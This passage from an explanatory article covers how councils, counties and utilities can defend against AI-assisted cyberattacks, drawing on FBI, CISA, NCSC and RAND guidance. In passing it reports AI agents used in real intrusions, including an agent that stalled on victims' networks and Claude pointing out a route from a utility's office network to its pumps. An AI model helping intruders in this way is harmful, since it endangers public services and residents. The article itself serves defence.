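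The directive binds only federal agencies. Inside Privacy reports that CISA "strongly encourages" everyone else to adopt similar policies. A county can use the four criteria to sort its own list at no cost.

Phishing-resistant login is a defence against attackers who can deceive many people with little effort. The FBI's previous campaign, Operation Winter SHIELD, recommended replacing codes sent by text message with security keys or passkeys tied to a device, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A person can type a code into a fake page, but a security key responds only to the genuine site. If an attacker uses AI to write a convincing message to each of 500 employees and 2 per cent fall for it, the attacker gets ten passwords but can't sign in with any of them if the accounts also require a security key.

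Software also signs in to systems, with no person present to touch a security key, so Countershift's second action covers the passwords and access keys built into programs. Constantin writes that teams should know what each key can reach and how to shut it off. Knowing this would limit the damage from stolen AI keys like those described earlier, and from forgotten keys to a payroll database.

Segmentation divides a network into parts with barriers between them. It helps against fast attacks because an intruder who takes over a library computer in ten minutes still has to find a way from there to the tax records. CISA also recommends giving each account and public-facing device only the access it needs, so that a single stolen password exposes less. The Mexican case offers some support for this, since the agent stalled on some victims' networks when it could find no way to other machines.

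Protected logs matter more when an attack may be over before anybody looks. CISA advises sending copies to a separate system that defenders monitor and an intruder can't easily tamper with. The FBI recommends keeping sign-in and administrative records for at least 90 days. Ninety days of records would have covered the whole seven-week Mexican campaign and left some time to notice it, but only a third of the nine-month campaign against Vietnam.

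Finally, somebody needs the authority to act. If an alert arrives at 2 a.m. and only the IT director can approve disabling an account, a three-hour intrusion may finish before the director responds. The FBI wants organisations to write down beforehand which actions happen automatically, what the person on call may do alone, and who decides if the usual approver can't be reached. The person responsible for the service also sets the conditions for shutting it down.

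This measure can lock out real users or interrupt a service people need if it is applied hastily. The FBI suggests starting with narrow protections that are easy to undo. It also notes that a restricted mode is safer than a full stop for some industrial systems. Water utilities would benefit from deciding which to use before an operator has to choose at night.

### What can a small public body do?

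Money is the obvious obstacle to following Countershift's recommendations. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, calls them solid in *Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative* (The IT Nerd, 2026), but says many municipalities lack the resources to carry them out. He would like the campaign to come with funding, and says such campaigns usually achieve little.

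A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person watching a network around the clock takes 4.2 full-time employees, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. A town with three IT staff can't do this, but if 20 towns shared a five-person team, each would pay for a quarter of a salary. Practitioners quoted in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) want federal money for this kind of shared monitoring and for regional teams that can help during an incident. Most of them work for security companies that might benefit, but the staffing arithmetic supports their case.

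A small public body can take some of the most useful steps without new money. The FBI's guide suits this because it begins with a single service, such as the website where residents pay their water bills. Staff pick two protections they already have and test them. After each test, they repeat an everyday task to check that residents can still pay.

The next job is to list every internet-facing system the service depends on, including those that suppliers run. CISA offers free scans to American government agencies and critical infrastructure organisations, which help to find systems missing from the list. An attacker with a framework will look for the same systems, so switching off old portals is probably a better use of time than reading about ARTEX.

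Automatic updates come next because they save both work and time. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* describes the British agency's advice to turn them on wherever possible and rank the remaining fixes by risk. Automatic updates don't help with software whose maker has stopped issuing them. The NCSC recommends replacing such software or bringing it back into support, especially if it faces the internet. A town that can't afford either should at least try to take the software off the public internet.

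Many small bodies depend on a contractor, and asking that contractor a good question may be their cheapest defence. The FBI suggests asking whether disabling an account also ends the sessions already open in every application, and how the contractor will demonstrate this. An intruder may stay signed in after the account is disabled, so the bureau recommends a test with a practice account that someone has left signed in.

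A town can also give security keys to the few people with administrator permissions and write a one-page list of who can disconnect what. Dividing up an old network properly is harder and may have to wait until the town next replaces it. A water utility should not wait to separate its office network from its pumps, since the connection between them is the route that Claude pointed out in Monterrey.

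### Do defenders gain from AI too?

AI assistants also help defenders, but the evidence of how much is no better than it is for attackers. The claim that Hugging Face saved days on its log analysis rests on a professional's judgement, as does Dragos's estimate for attack tools. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, but that figure doesn't measure how many break-ins they prevented.

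Finding flaws faster helps defenders only as far as they can act on what they find. Suppose a council can fix 20 flaws a month and an AI tool raises the number it knows about from 20 to 60. The council can now choose the 20 most dangerous, but it still fixes only 20, so it gains much less than the threefold rise in known flaws would suggest. The other 40 remain unfixed, and an attacker with the same tool needs only one of them.

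David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, makes a related argument in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's observation that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker needs a working exploit, but a defender who wants to install a patch may also need the benefits office to accept an hour of downtime, the supplier to agree, and somebody to pay for overtime. AI can write the patch more easily than it can get everyone's agreement to install it.

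Mistakes by AI agents also hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose agent crashes a server moves on to another target, but a council whose own agent switches off payroll has a crisis. Martin reports that Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not mature enough to rely on.

The NCSC's longer-term answer is a national system called Cyber Shield. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes "red" agents that would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that would defend against attacks, both controlled by the organisations they protect. The system is still a plan, so it is not evidence that defenders have gained anything. A commentator quoted by SecurityWeek doubts that organisations with old infrastructure and slow patching could defend themselves at machine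 speed. A good part of the public sector fits that description. For now, a small public body could more realistically use an AI assistant to explain alerts or summarise logs, provided that someone checks the answers.

### What would make the evidence better?

RAND's Aguirre and colleagues propose that AI companies and the analysts who track attackers together build a widely accessible database linking misuse of AI to malicious activity. At present, a company might have a record of someone asking for help with a break-in, while a county has an unexplained burst of activity in its logs from the same hour. Each record is ambiguous alone, but combining them could raise a 39 per cent suspicion to near certainty.

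A shared database could also help estimate how many cases nobody finds. Suppose AI companies identify 100 AI-assisted break-ins in a year from their customers' accounts, and government agencies independently identify 80 from victims' networks. If 20 appear on both lists, the agencies found a fifth of the companies' cases. If the agencies' 80 cases are also a fifth of all cases, the total is about 400, although the two lists together contain only 160.

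Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. For break-ins, the method would still work if some attackers used open-weight models that no company can monitor, as long as agencies were as likely to spot those attackers as any others. Careless attackers are a bigger problem because they are easier for both agencies and AI companies to catch, which makes the overlap between the two sets of cases too large and the estimated total too small. The estimate would also be too low if agencies recognised AI use mostly because a company had tipped them off.

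Such a database would be hard to run. An attacker's prompts can contain the victim's passwords and citizens' records, so someone would have to remove these before opening the database to many users. Victims may also be reluctant to contribute, especially if they have denied being breached.

Aguirre and colleagues also want regulators to require AI developers to report how much uplift their models might provide, and researchers to agree on standard tests for measuring it. A developer could comply by reporting "no significant effect" from a trial too small to detect one, so the rule should at least require developers to report the range of effects consistent with the data and describe what the control group could use. RAND's advice to focus on bottleneck tasks is also sensible, because a small gain there could lead to many more successful attacks.

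The federal directive mostly concerns vulnerabilities, and agencies must fix the most dangerous ones by its deadlines. FedRAMP is also making its new rules on detecting, evaluating and reporting vulnerabilities mandatory by 7 December 2026. These requirements should reduce the number of easy ways in, but how fast an agency patches is not evidence of how often attackers use AI.

Countershift encourages organisations to report suspected intrusions to the FBI without waiting for certainty. The FBI is responsible for identifying other targets of the same campaign, so one county's report can help other counties. The report would be more useful as evidence if the county also recorded how it concluded that AI was involved, whether from a recovered log, a provider's record or only a burst of traffic. CISA could publish counts in those three categories without naming victims.
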